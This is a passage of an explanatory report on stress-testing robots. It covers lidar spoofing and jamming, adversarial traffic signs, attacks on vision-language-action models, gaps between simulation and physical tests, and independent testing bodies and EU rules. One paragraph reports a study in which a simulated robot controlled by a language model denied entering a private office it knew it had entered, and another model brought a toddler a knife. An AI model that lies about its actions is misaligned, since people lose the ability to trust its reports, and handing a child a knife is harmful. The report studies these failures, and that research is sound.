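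Buildings and furniture normally make scan matching more reliable because they provide features in many directions. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor attack designed for such places. In simulations on a university campus, the attack caused an error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for the earlier method of adding points. In a physical test indoors, it succeeded nearly every time against all three programs tested. Two of those programs also use inertial sensors, which the 2025 paper had suggested as a defence.

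"Nearly every time" overstates the indoor result, because the researchers ran the software 100 times on each recording with different random settings. This shows that the software failed consistently on the same data, but not that 100 separate attacks would succeed. The attack also requires a predictable scan, so lidars with randomised timing or coded pulses may resist it.

### Commercial cars and traffic signs

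Research on traffic signs shows that a finished product can differ considerably from the software that researchers usually attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested printed patterns that earlier studies had used to hide signs from recognition software. They drove four recent car models towards altered stop signs and speed limit signs, with three runs for each of 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern.

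Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, and the rest never worked. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original studies tried their patterns on unfamiliar software. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car model, which recognised every altered speed limit sign. One method had fooled a commercial car in its original study but failed on all four cars tested here. Because each combination was run only three times, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 37% for the two that worked and as high as 63% for any of the others.

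Part of the explanation may be that cars remember signs. The team showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still remembered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it. A fake sign has to work only once. If an attack has an independent chance p of working at each of m moments, then

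chance of hiding a real sign = pᵐ

chance of showing a fake sign = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p = 0.5 and m = 5, the first is 3% and the second is 97%. A test that averaged results over individual camera images would score both attacks at 50%.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the patterns fooled the car that had it, and every attack failed on the car without it. The researchers did not test fake signs on the cars. They also drove at only 5 mph (8 km/h), the limit in the car park they used. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed but about 3 seconds at 35 mph, so on the road it would have fewer chances to recognise a sign. The low success rate may understate the danger at normal speeds.

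Tests of a single component can therefore overstate the danger of hiding a sign and understate the danger of showing a fake one. The 2025 review of sensor attacks gives a lidar example. Modern lidars make it difficult for an attacker to create a false car close enough to trigger hard braking. But if a false car farther away seems to move, the prediction software may forecast a collision and the vehicle may brake anyway. A test of the object detector alone would record only a false detection at a distance. The review's analysis is qualitative and excludes single-network systems such as vision-language-action models.

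### Comparing scans and sensors

One possible defence is to compare each scan with earlier ones, since real cars do not appear or vanish in an instant. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks on recorded Waymo driving data and tested nine detection programs. In the widest removal attack, a program that used 32 scans missed the target half the time, while one that used a single scan missed it 77% of the time. But when the attack was concentrated on a narrower area, every program missed the target at least 94% of the time.

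Programs that used several scans accepted more false objects. In the hardest test, a program that used eight scans accepted 54% of false cars, while the single-scan program accepted 32%. The researchers suspect a common training method, in which developers add examples by pasting cars from one recording into another. This may teach the programs to accept cars that have no plausible history in earlier scans.

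Checking different sensors against each other is another possible defence, but software that combines their data may not notice a conflict. The one program in *ATLAS* that used both cameras and lidar missed 68% of targets in the widest removal attack and accepted 37% of false cars in the hardest test. It did little better than programs that used lidar alone. Extra lidars may not help either. Sato and colleagues note that each usually covers a different area, and that an attacker could target several at once.

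*D-SLAMSpoof* includes a more explicit check, which compares the speed and direction calculated from lidar with those from inertial or wheel sensors. If they disagree too much, the robot ignores the lidar position, navigates with the other sensors, and restarts its lidar localisation after the attack. In simulations, 96% of the alarms were correct and the check detected 97% of the errors caused by attacks. Nagata and colleagues found it hard to choose the right settings for an unfamiliar route. If the check relies on wheel sensors, wheel slip could also cause false alarms, as it can with satellite cross-checks.

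Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) tested a defence against physical jamming of a lidar in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*. The defence uses the raw light signal, which lidars normally discard after calculating each distance. In lidars that measure many directions at once, an outside laser produces the same pattern in all the measurements, whereas real echoes differ with the distance of each object. A neural network uses this difference to remove the false pulses.

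The researchers trained the network only on simulated attacks, then tested it on a production-ready lidar. The network recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles when the lidar was stationary and 73% when it was moving at up to 30.5 km/h. In the stationary tests, detection was about as good as without an attack. The driving tests had no attack-free baseline because the team could not repeat the same drive with the jamming off. The method needs a lidar that provides its raw signal. The team ran it on a powerful graphics card that a small delivery robot might not be able to carry.

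A simpler response is for the robot to slow down when it recognises the scattered points that jamming leaves. Sato and colleagues recommend this but did not test it. A test should include fog and a dirty lidar window as well as jamming, to measure how often the robot slows down without an attack. It should also include long attacks, because a robot that stops during one could block the road.

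## What simulation finds and what it misses

Some attacks affect real robots differently than simulated ones. In simulations by Nagata and colleagues, adding false lidar points did more harm than removing real ones, but their physical test showed the opposite. Engineers still rely heavily on simulation because they can run far more tests that way, including some that would be too dangerous with real people and hardware.

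### The case for simulation

Testing every combination of the six stresses described earlier would take 21,870 runs. At two minutes each, these would occupy a test site for about 18 working weeks, while a computer cluster running 100 copies of a simulator at normal speed would finish in just over seven hours. Physical tests also need people to set up each scene and repair the robot. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) describes this manual effort as substantial for each new task or environment, though the company has a commercial interest in simulation.

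A simulator can also repeat a run exactly, so testers can keep the same fog, pedestrian and sensor noise and change only the network delay. In physical tests, the battery drains a little and the fog moves between runs.

Some tests, such as whether a robot will hand a knife to a toddler, are acceptable only in simulation. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then in control of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in the written version, but they often failed to understand their surroundings when controlling the robot. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100 simulations, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had.

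The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these figures do not estimate how often the models would fail in a home. But they show that a written test can miss failures that appear when a model has to interpret a scene and act in it. A physical robot might do better or worse, because a knife may be easier or harder to recognise in a real kitchen than in a rendered one.

### Searching for layouts that defeat a robot

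Randomly chosen tests waste many runs on easy cases. A search program can instead use each result to choose a harder test. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025) adapted such a program, Surrealist, to ANYbotics' four-legged inspection robot ANYmal. Surrealist starts with a simple scene, such as a 10-metre route between two boxes. It moves, resizes or rotates the obstacles, reruns the simulation, and favours changes that bring the robot closer to an obstacle.

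The researchers used five starting scenes to generate 429 tests against an experimental navigation program, A. They ran the same tests on a second program, B, and then generated 422 new tests against B.

| Program and tests | Reached the goal | Stopped by the collision safety function | Other outcomes, mainly timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, on tests generated against A | 40.3% | 42.2% | 17.5% |
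| B, on tests generated against A | 71.2% | 7.7% | 21.1% |
| B, on tests generated against B | 68.3% | 11.1% | 20.6% |

Comparing the first two rows favours B, because Surrealist chose those tests to exploit A's weaknesses. Comparing each program on the tests generated against it is fairer, and B still leads by 28 percentage points. These figures don't estimate success rates in a real factory, where most routes are easier.

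The tests also showed how A failed. At gaps narrower than 1.5 metres, it either went so close to an obstacle that the safety function stopped it, or did not enter a gap that was wide enough and ran out of time looking for another route.

ANYbotics then used Surrealist for six months on its own navigation software. All eight engineers who answered a survey rated it effective or very effective at finding unknown failures. Half had slight concerns about the reality gap, and the rest had none. One wrote that Surrealist had already produced every failure they had seen. But field tests of the current release revealed two new types of failure, which the team asked the researchers to reproduce in simulation. The engineers also pointed out that the simulated obstacles were simpler than real industrial equipment, and that the tests did not include moving objects or realistic sensor noise.

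### Injecting faults into a simulated humanoid

In fault injection, testers deliberately corrupt part of a running system to see how the rest responds. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (Ghosh, Sowa and Zhang, 2026) applied this method to a simulated Unitree G1 with a safety filter, which is software that changes a robot's planned movement if it would cause a collision. The researchers left the virtual obstacles where they were and corrupted the measured distances just before the filter used them, so any extra collisions came from the false distances, not from a harder scene. Physical fog affects several sensors at once, which makes it difficult to isolate a cause in this way.

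One fault added random errors to the distances, and another delayed them by up to ten simulation steps. A filter based on potential fields, which pushes the robot away from obstacles, deteriorated sharply under random errors but had the fewest collisions under delay. A developer who tested only one fault could choose the wrong filter for the other.

In a separate test, the researchers varied the number of obstacles. The table shows how many simulation steps the robot spent in collision.

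| Safety filter | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | 0 | 35 | 106 |
| Potential field | 0 | 258 | 646 |
| Sliding mode | 0 | 168 | 96 |
| Sublevel safe set | 0 | 164 | 136 |
| Safe set algorithm | 166 | 314 | 294 |

With five obstacles, four of the filters looked equally safe. The control barrier function did best with 15 obstacles, and sliding mode did best with 30. But three filters had fewer collision steps with 30 obstacles than with 15, which suggests that chance or the exact layout mattered as much as crowding. Counting collision steps also gives one long contact a worse score than several brief ones, although the brief ones could be more dangerous.

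More runs would help, but simulating a model this detailed is slow, and full runs of this benchmark often took several hours for each random starting condition. Ghosh and colleagues studied a single benchmark task and call the noise and delay results preliminary.

### Where the reality gap comes from

A simulator includes only the stresses that someone has modelled. In a simulator that does not calculate motor temperature, the Go2 that overheated after 19 minutes would walk until its battery ran out. To reproduce the overheating, the simulator would need to model motor temperature as well as the load, the air around the motors and any dust on the casing.

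*Simulation Didn't Teach us This* (Sood, 2026) draws on eight years of deployments by the robot maker Burro and cites sensor interference and changing greenhouse environments among the conditions that no simulation had predicted. Burro has an interest in presenting its field experience as hard to replace, but the greenhouse example is plausible. Plants grow and staff move equipment, so a virtual greenhouse built from a scan in March may not match the building in June.

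Even when a simulator includes a stress, it may model it unrealistically. Simulated sensor noise is often independent from one reading to the next, so a robot can average it out. If each distance reading has a typical random error of 10 cm, averaging 25 readings reduces the error to about 2 cm. But if a reflection makes every reading 10 cm too long, the average will also be 10 cm too long, however many readings the robot takes. The error can be even larger if the lidar misses a pane of glass entirely. A robot that tolerates a lot of simulated noise may therefore fail when a much smaller error persists across readings.

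Contact between objects is also difficult to model. To hold an object of mass m between two fingers, each finger has to press with a force of at least

F = mg/(2μ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ the coefficient of friction. For a 0.5 kg object, this is 4.9 newtons if μ is 0.5, and 8.2 newtons if a film of water reduces μ to 0.3. A robot that grips with 6 newtons will hold the object every time in a simulator that uses the first value, and drop it every time in the wet. Chur and colleagues also list the deformation of materials as a source of differences, and a soft package changes shape as the fingers close.

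Timing errors can be harder to notice. Many simulators freeze the virtual world while the robot's software calculates its next move. The real world keeps moving, so a physical robot travelling at 1.2 metres per second covers 30 cm during a 0.25-second calculation, while the simulated robot stays still. The difference grows if the real computer is hot and running slowly.

A simulator can also make a stress too severe, as may have happened with the false points in Nagata and colleagues' simulations. A developer who relied on those simulations might have spent money on the less serious problem.

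### Sixty disturbances on a real rover

In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) compared simulated and physical failures one by one. They used a LeoRover, a small wheeled robot that follows a taped track using a camera and a neural network. To stress it, they added up to ten small circles of random noise at fixed places in the camera image, covering less than 10% of the image.

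A search program looked for circles that changed the rover's steering as much as possible while altering few pixels. It prioritized the parts of the image that most influenced the network's steering. Each search took about 1.6 hours on a laptop. In a typical search, 70% of the resulting disturbances made the simulated rover leave the track, compared with 54% for an unguided search.

The researchers ran each of 600 disturbances from the guided search twice in simulation. Physical runs required manual setup, battery checks and resets, so the researchers tested only 60 disturbances on the real rover, once each. Half of these had made the simulated rover leave the track. After every recharge or reconnection, the rover had to complete two laps without a disturbance before testing continued.

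With two simulated runs for each physical one, the study has 120 comparisons:

| Simulated result | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Stayed on the track | 28 | 31 |

The simulator's precision, the share of its predicted failures that also happened on the real track, was 58 out of 61, or 95%. Its recall, the share of real failures that it predicted, was 58 out of 86, or 67%. The most important figure for safety is that 28 (47%) of the 59 simulated runs in which the rover stayed on the track corresponded to a physical failure. A clean simulated run was therefore only weak evidence that the real rover would cope.

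The simulator had high precision, so it was good at identifying disturbances that were almost certain to cause a failure. Overall, though, it was hardly better than predicting failure every time. The simulator was right in 74% of the comparisons, and the constant guess would have been right in 72%, because the real rover left the track that often.

The recall depends on how the researchers chose the sample. If 70% of the disturbances had failed in simulation, as in a typical search, and the simulator's predictions had been equally reliable, recall would have been about 82%. The 47% would not have changed, because it covers only the runs that the simulator classed as safe. That estimate is imprecise, however, because the 59 safe predictions come from only about 30 disturbances. The true share could plausibly be from 30% to 64%.

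Some of the failures that the simulation missed may be due to the shape of the real track rather than the simulator's physics. The virtual track was a large oval with long straights, while the real one was U-shaped, with shorter straights and tighter turns that left the rover less room to recover. Sohail and colleagues chose different shapes to find out whether the disturbances worked on more than one track. They use the difference to explain why the real rover usually failed sooner, but attribute the missed failures to factors such as friction, lighting and camera noise.

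The two settings also had different definitions of failure. The simulated rover failed when its centre strayed too far from the middle of the track. The real one failed when both front wheels had crossed the line and the line was out of the camera's view. Running the same 60 disturbances on a virtual copy of the U-shaped track, with a matching definition of failure, would show how much of the gap remained.

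Among the 27 disturbances that caused failures both in simulation and on the real track, those that caused failures sooner in simulation also tended to do so on the track, with a correlation of 0.62 between failure times. The study's p-value of 0.00000025 appears to treat the 58 matching comparisons as independent. Treating only the 27 disturbances as independent gives a p-value of about 0.0006, which is still strong evidence of a relationship. Testers could therefore use simulated failure times to decide which disturbances to try first.

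The noise was digital, so the study did not test whether a simulator can reproduce a physical stress such as mud on a lens. Simulating such a stress would add another possible source of error.

### Eight sensor attacks on a real arm

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Menace*, simulated eight physical attacks on sensors and then carried them out. Six disrupted cameras with laser light, projected images, electromagnetic interference or ultrasound, and two disrupted the microphone that picked up spoken instructions. To simulate some attacks, the researchers recorded the effect on a real sensor and added it to the simulated images or sound. For others, they imitated effects that earlier studies had documented.

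The study tested four vision-language-action models on four sets of simulated tasks, then on a real Franka arm picking up and placing blocks. Each physical result comes from ten attempts. The table shows two of the models, π0 and π0-fast. The simulated ranges cover the four task sets, with camera attacks at their strongest setting.

| Attack | π0, simulated | π0, real arm | π0-fast, simulated | π0-fast, real arm |
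|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85–99% | 10 of 10 | 60–97% | 10 of 10 |
| Laser blinding | 24–78% | 0 of 10 | 36–85% | 0 of 10 |
| Projected light | 77–98% | 1 of 10 | 59–98% | 0 of 10 |
| Coloured bands from a laser | 40–96% | 3 of 10 | 51–94% | 0 of 10 |
| Coloured bands from interference | 81–99% | 6 of 10 | 54–99% | 0 of 10 |
| Part of the image missing | 45–95% | 0 of 10 | 48–95% | 0 of 10 |
| Blur from ultrasound | 31–83% | 1 of 10 | 41–96% | 0 of 10 |
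| Instruction drowned out | 5–28% | 0 of 10 | 7–65% | 3 of 10 |
| False instruction added | 57–92% | 9 of 10 | 64–98% | 9 of 10 |

Lu and colleagues report "strong alignment between physical and simulation conclusions". This is fair if the conclusion is only that the attacks can make these models fail, but it does not hold for the size of the effect. In all 12 camera-attack comparisons in the table, the real arm did worse than the simulated arm did on its worst task set.

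The microphone results match much better, possibly because there is less physics to get wrong. The researchers simulated a drowned-out instruction by replacing it with the word "None".

One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 40%, but chance cannot explain the result for projected light. If π0's true success rate were 77%, the bottom of the simulated range, its chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts would be about 1 in 70,000.

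The different task may explain part of the gap. π0 placed the blocks in all ten attempts without an attack, but the task may have required a clearer view than the simulated tasks did. The researchers also adapted the models with different data, using one hour of demonstrations for the real arm and the simulator's own datasets for the simulated tasks. They suspect that π0 and π0-fast had memorised links between scenes, instructions and movements, which would let them finish a familiar simulated task with a poor picture. One hour of real demonstrations may have left the models more dependent on the camera images.

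The real attacks may also have been stronger. In the simulator, a number for the strength of projected light sets how heavily a pattern is blended into the image. A real projector has no equivalent setting, and a real camera may adjust its exposure in response to the extra light.

Testers could separate these explanations without moving the arm. They would photograph the same scene with the real attack on and off, add the simulated attack to the clean photo, and run the model on both attacked images. If the model produced different movements for the two images, the simulated attack would be inaccurate. If it produced the same movements, the task or the training data would be the more likely cause.

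The gap could mislead developers who are choosing defences. In simulation, projected light was one of the least harmful strong attacks on π0, so a developer with a limited budget might have ignored it. The study's own defence adds simulated attacks to the training data. In simulation, it raised OpenVLA's success rate under moderate ultrasound blur from 0% to 67% on one task set, but the study does not report results for it on the real arm, so it still needs a physical test.

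### A patterned ball

Results are easier to interpret when the simulated and physical tests match more closely. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same type of two-armed robot and five of the same tasks in both settings. The researchers placed a ball with a 3 cm radius in the robot's workspace. A search program had designed the ball's pattern in simulation to make π0 and another vision-language-action model, RDT, fail. For the physical tests, the researchers 3D-printed the ball and applied the pattern.

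| Average over the five tasks | RDT, simulated | RDT, real robot | π0, simulated | π0, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success without the ball | 58% | 43% | 76% | 60% |
| Success with the ball | 27% | 18% | 37% | 28% |
| Drop in percentage points | 31 | 26 | 39 | 32 |
| Drop as a share of the baseline | 54% | 59% | 51% | 53% |

Yang and colleagues report transfer rates of 81.4% for RDT and 82.2% for π0. The transfer rate is the percentage-point drop in success on the real robot divided by the drop in simulation. As a share of baseline success, the ball did slightly more harm on the real robot than in simulation. The transfer rates are below 100% because both models had lower baselines on the real robot, so they had fewer successes to lose.

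The study does not report a test with a plain ball. An unfamiliar object of any colour might distract the models or get in an arm's way, so the pattern may not account for the whole drop. Testing a plain ball of the same size in the same positions would show how much of the drop the pattern caused.

The transfer rates for individual tasks are also surprisingly uniform, at 79% to 84% in all ten combinations of model and task. Even if each rate were based on 100 physical attempts with the ball and 100 without it, chance alone would typically shift it by 13 percentage points or more. The study does not report the number of physical attempts, so the uniformity is hard to assess.

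### Checking a simulator against physical data

Engineers can start calibrating a simulator by measuring individual parts of the robot's behaviour. For a delivery robot, they might measure tyre grip on dry and icy ground, the delay between sensing and braking, and the lidar's errors at several fog densities, then set the simulator to match. Simulating a range of values is safer than using an average, because the robot will meet surfaces with more and less grip than those they measured.

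Engineers can replay a real drive by giving the virtual robot the recorded motor commands. If the real robot needs 1.4 metres to stop on ice and the virtual one needs 1.1 metres, the simulator underestimates the stopping distance by 30 cm, which is the more dangerous kind of error. The engineers can correct the braking model, but they have to check it on drives they did not use for the correction, because a simulator with enough adjustable settings can match almost any single recording and still predict the next one badly.

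A replay also leaves out the robot's reactions. When the software controls the robot, a small error in position changes what the camera sees, which changes the next movement and may increase the error. Engineers therefore need matched trials, in which the real and virtual robots run the same software on the same task, with the same layout, stress and definition of failure. The LeoRover study lacked a matching track, and *Phantom Menace* lacked a matching task.

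The physical trials should include cases that the simulator classed as safe. Most of the surveyed ANYbotics engineers found simulation very valuable for deciding which physical tests to run first. But if testers repeat only the simulated failures on hardware, they will never discover one that the simulator missed. With physical results from both groups, they can correct the simulator's overall failure rate:

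real failure rate = sa + (1 − s)b

Here s is the share of cases that fail in simulation, a is the share of those that also fail in physical tests, and b is the share of cases that pass in simulation but fail in physical tests, out of all that pass in simulation. For the rover, s = 70%, a = 95% and b = 47%, which gives an estimated physical failure rate of 81%, compared with 70% in simulation.

Missed failures matter more as robots become more reliable. Suppose only 1% of cases fail in simulation, 95% of those also fail physically, and 1% of the cases that pass in simulation fail physically too. The real failure rate is then 1.9%, almost double the simulated rate, and just over half of the failures come from cases that passed in simulation. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of such cases fail physically, testers would need 299 physical runs of them without a failure.

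Engineers can also check a simulator by recreating the conditions of a field failure and seeing whether the virtual robot fails in the same way. If it does not, the simulator probably lacks something that contributed to the failure. The ANYbotics engineers rated such tests 4.4 out of 5 for checking that a fix works, but only 3.3 for finding the cause of a failure. Three of the eight said turning a real incident into a simulated test took a lot of effort. They suggested generating the scenes automatically from the robot's own depth data.

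A successful check of a simulator against physical data covers only the conditions in that data. A simulator that predicts braking well on dry concrete may still predict it poorly on ice. Accepting a robot for icy streets based on that simulator would be simulation-only validation, meaning acceptance based on virtual tests with no physical trial of the relevant stress. New tyres or a new camera would also make the check out of date.

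## Who runs the tests and what independence adds

A test is independent if the robot's maker does not control its conditions, how it is run or how the results are reported. Independence is separate from realism, since a company can run a physical trial of its own robot and an outsider can test the same robot in simulation.

Unitree's robot walked at −47.4 °C in a physical test, but Unitree prepared the robot and publicised the result itself. Makers can also run simulations and report unwelcome findings, as Bhamidipaty and colleagues did when they tested Anthropic's models through an Anthropic research programme.

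Artificial Analysis, an outside benchmarking firm, ran the simulation in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). It had language models control a virtual Unitree G1 in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes per task. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Lighting changed from scene to scene, but so did the rooms and task details, so the score does not isolate the effect of lighting.

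In *RoboChallenge* (2025), outside organisers run physical robots that developers can use online. The organisers have released the recorded movements and videos from all their tests.

Independence is harder to judge when several companies supply parts of the robot and the test. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes a benchmark built by the chipmaker Nvidia on which Nvidia's newest model ranks first. Engineers at one company may share assumptions about which tasks matter, so this can happen without cheating. In Hugging Face's *Generalist Robot Policy Evaluation in Simulation with NVIDIA Isaac Lab-Arena and LeRobot*, Nvidia supplies both the simulator and the computer inside one of the robots on which developers can then deploy their programs. A buyer who wants an independent result needs to ask who made the model and the simulator as well as the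 robot.

### LE.IA in France

LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory, has evaluated AI systems since 2008. Its AI laboratory, LE.IA, has three platforms for robots.

The simulation platform can run several million variations of an environment and repeat any of them exactly. When the robot is also simulated, LNE evaluates the algorithm without the control loop or the robot's processing time. A robot that brakes too late because its computer is slow could therefore pass.

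On the immersion platform, a real robot stands inside a 300° projection screen while a motion-capture system tracks it and a virtual copy makes the same movements in the simulator. This test includes the robot's actual computing speed and battery life. According to agrifoodTEF's *Laboratory of Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (LE.IA)*, a page from a European network of test sites for farm and food robots, LE.IA can simulate places such as a flat or a road, along with weather, lighting and sound.

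Projected fog affects only what the cameras see. A lidar pulse would cross clear air and reflect off the screen, and a stereo camera might measure the distance to the screen instead of to the obstacle shown on it. Projectors are also far dimmer than direct sun. To test a lidar in fog, engineers would need real fog or a way to feed artificial signals into the sensor.

agrifoodTEF's *LE.IA Action* describes the third platform, a physical area with a climate chamber, tracking cameras, rough ground, mazes, handles and valves. Its movement and handling modules are based on NIST's standards. The cameras record the robot's true position, so they can expose silent failures.

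LNE is a third party, but its tests are only partly independent. Clients pay for them, though small European companies may get a discount through an EU programme. LNE helps clients choose metrics and develop an evaluation plan, so it may judge a robot by a plan it helped the client write. It then sends the client the report. LNE does not promise to publish results in its description of the service, so the client may be free to keep a bad result private.

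### China's national centres and the Hangzhou test ground

China's National Development and Reform Commission has approved six national robot test centres. The Guangzhou centre dates from 2015 and belongs to the state-owned engineering group SINOMACH. In January 2026 it signed a partnership with the humanoid maker UBTECH, according to Gasgoo's *To jointly enhance the quality of humanoid robots and components* (2026). The two plan to build a validation platform for robot components, test complete humanoids and cooperate on standards.

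The Chongqing centre made a similar agreement in August 2026 with a humanoid developer, Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics. The Liangjiang New Area government's *Liangjiang's robot testing company shines at 2026 World Robot Conference* (2026) describes the Chongqing centre as the only national third-party robot testing institution in central and western China.

These partnerships give testers early access to new designs and to makers' knowledge of which faults deserve a test. But a maker that helps write a standard may favour conditions its robots already handle well. If its humanoid overheats at 45 °C, for example, it has a reason to argue for a 40 °C test. The risk is smaller if competitors and buyers also help set the test levels. Both centres have announced what they will work on with the makers, but neither specified in its announcement who will pay for the tests or whether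 the results will be public.

Hangzhou's outdoor robot test ground opened on 24 October 2025, and robots from nine companies were soon using it. The Hangzhou government's *China's first outdoor robot testing ground launched in Hangzhou* describes a core area of 4,600 square metres, with access to nearby mines, factories and natural terrain. The site exposes robots to rain, heat and rough ground. To "graduate", a robot has to pass benchmarks that range from climbing stairs to running around the clock.

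Testing in natural weather is realistic, but it makes results hard to compare. A robot that graduated in November would not have been tested in a Hangzhou summer, and two robots tested a week apart might face very different rain. The site is also a training ground, so a robot may pass on stairs it has already practised on. Keeping a separate set of obstacles for the final test would show whether the robot can cope with unfamiliar ones.

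### RoboColosseum and published failures

RoboColosseum is a project to share physical robots for testing, in partnership with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises Hugging Face's announcement that the partners plan to offer 10,000 hours on more than 100 robots in 140 environments and to publish every attempt, including failures. The robots range from small hobby arms to Franka arms and Unitree G1 humanoids.

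Dividing 10,000 hours evenly among the 140 environments would give each about 71 hours. At 30 attempts an hour, that is enough for each of ten control programs to make 30 attempts under each of seven conditions. But all 140 environments could be warm, dry and well lit. The project would reveal much about environmental stress only if its organisers varied and measured conditions such as light, temperature or network delay. O'Shei mentions no such tests in describing the plans.

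*Rollout then Recycle* (2026) compares eight benchmarks that use real robots and finds that none has released its attempts as a labelled dataset. The paper provides such a dataset, with 3,718 recordings: 3,118 attempts by seven control programs on 12 tasks, and 600 demonstrations. One operator supervised all three robot stations and decided when to stop a failing attempt. Because the recordings are public, other researchers can check those decisions.

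Public recordings can partly compensate for a conflict of interest. The Information's *Hugging Face Is Making A Big Robotics Push* reports that Nvidia is buying Hugging Face, one of RoboColosseum's partners. Nvidia develops models that control robots, so the partner would belong to a company with products in the competition. If the project publishes every attempt, outsiders can check whether Nvidia's models faced the same conditions as their rivals. The recordings would not show how any model performs under conditions the organisers chose not to test.

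| Facility | Who pays | Who chooses the conditions | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| LE.IA | The client, sometimes with an EU-funded discount | LNE and the client | No promise of publication; the client gets the report |
| Guangzhou and Chongqing centres | Not stated in the announcements | Partly the makers, through joint work on standards | The agreements, but no test results in the announcements |
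| Hangzhou test ground | Not stated by the local government | The site sets benchmarks, and the weather varies | The number of companies, but no scores in the announcement |
| RoboColosseum | Not stated in O'Shei's account | The project's partners | Every attempt, if the plan goes ahead |

### What outsiders add

Independent testers can choose conditions that a robot's maker would prefer to avoid. The organisers of Jammertest, for instance, decide which false satellite signals to transmit. An independent laboratory can also test a robot slightly beyond its advertised limits, where its fallback behaviour matters most.

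An outside tester can also put competing products through the same conditions. This is difficult on a large scale because lighting, layouts and even robots of the same model differ. *RoboArena* (2025) handles these differences by having evaluators at many sites choose their own tasks and compare two control programs at a time, without knowing which is which. Both programs face the same scene, so a dim laboratory affects both. But 30 programs make 435 possible pairs, and *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that some rankings are uncertain because there are many programs and few evaluators.

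Independent testing is much less useful if the maker controls which results are published. Suppose an honest laboratory gives ten runs to a robot that succeeds 70% of the time. The robot has a 15% chance of scoring at least 9 out of 10. If the maker commissions five such tests and publishes only the best, the chance that the published score is that high rises to 55%, and the score is misleading even though the laboratory did nothing wrong. To prevent this, the laboratory could announce each test before it begins and later list any withheld result, much as NIST marks a developer's withheld score "abstained".

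### What makers can do better

Makers can start testing before the robot is complete. They know which parts are close to their limits, and they can read joint temperatures and software data that an outsider may not see. They can also test every software update. If a maker releases an update each month and an outside laboratory tests the robot once a year, 11 of the 12 versions reach customers without an outside test.

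Internal testing also lets developers keep their models private. *RoboChallenge* describes two ways to submit a program for outside evaluation, either as a model that the evaluator runs or as a complete software package with the model inside. Both give the evaluator a copy of the model. A developer who controls the robot over the internet can keep the model private, but the evaluator cannot easily tell whether a person is helping, and network delay affects the test.

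Temporary secrecy can also protect the public, because a detailed report on a new lidar attack might help attackers before the maker has fixed the weakness. That is a good reason to delay publishing some technical details, but not to permanently hide that a robot failed.

One practical arrangement would be for makers to test continuously and outsiders to check a sample. If an outsider repeats 30 randomly chosen tests and gets the maker's reported result every time, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 10% of the maker's results would fail to repeat. The outsider should also add its own test conditions, since the sample can include only those the maker tried. Buyers, insurers or public agencies could pay for these checks so that the outsider does not depend on the maker for its next contract.

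### Machinery rules in the EU

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will cover most ground robots and factory arms sold in the EU. According to a Northern Ireland Assembly document, it will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The directive applies until then.

Under the new regulation, makers can assess most machines themselves. But a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a government, must take part in assessing systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning" that perform safety functions. An example is a learned system that stops a robot when a person approaches. It is debatable whether the wording covers a neural network that stops learning before sale.

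The maker chooses the notified body. In one procedure, the body examines the technical file and a sample machine, and either runs the tests or has them done elsewhere. In another, it audits the maker's quality system, and the maker's staff do much of the testing. The regulation does not rule out simulation as part of the evidence.

The regulation requires control systems to withstand operating stresses, external influences and reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. Those terms are broad enough to include cold, interference and spoofing, but the regulation does not specify how dense the fog in a test should be, which false signal to use or how many runs to do.

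### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those from their surroundings. They also need protection against inputs designed to make a model err, which could include a false lidar echo or a patterned ball. Article 15 does not set test levels or name weather conditions. Other parts of the act, and the laws for particular products, determine whether a maker can assess its own system.

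In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how these requirements apply to robots. Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, points out in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. For drones, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it makes aviation rules.

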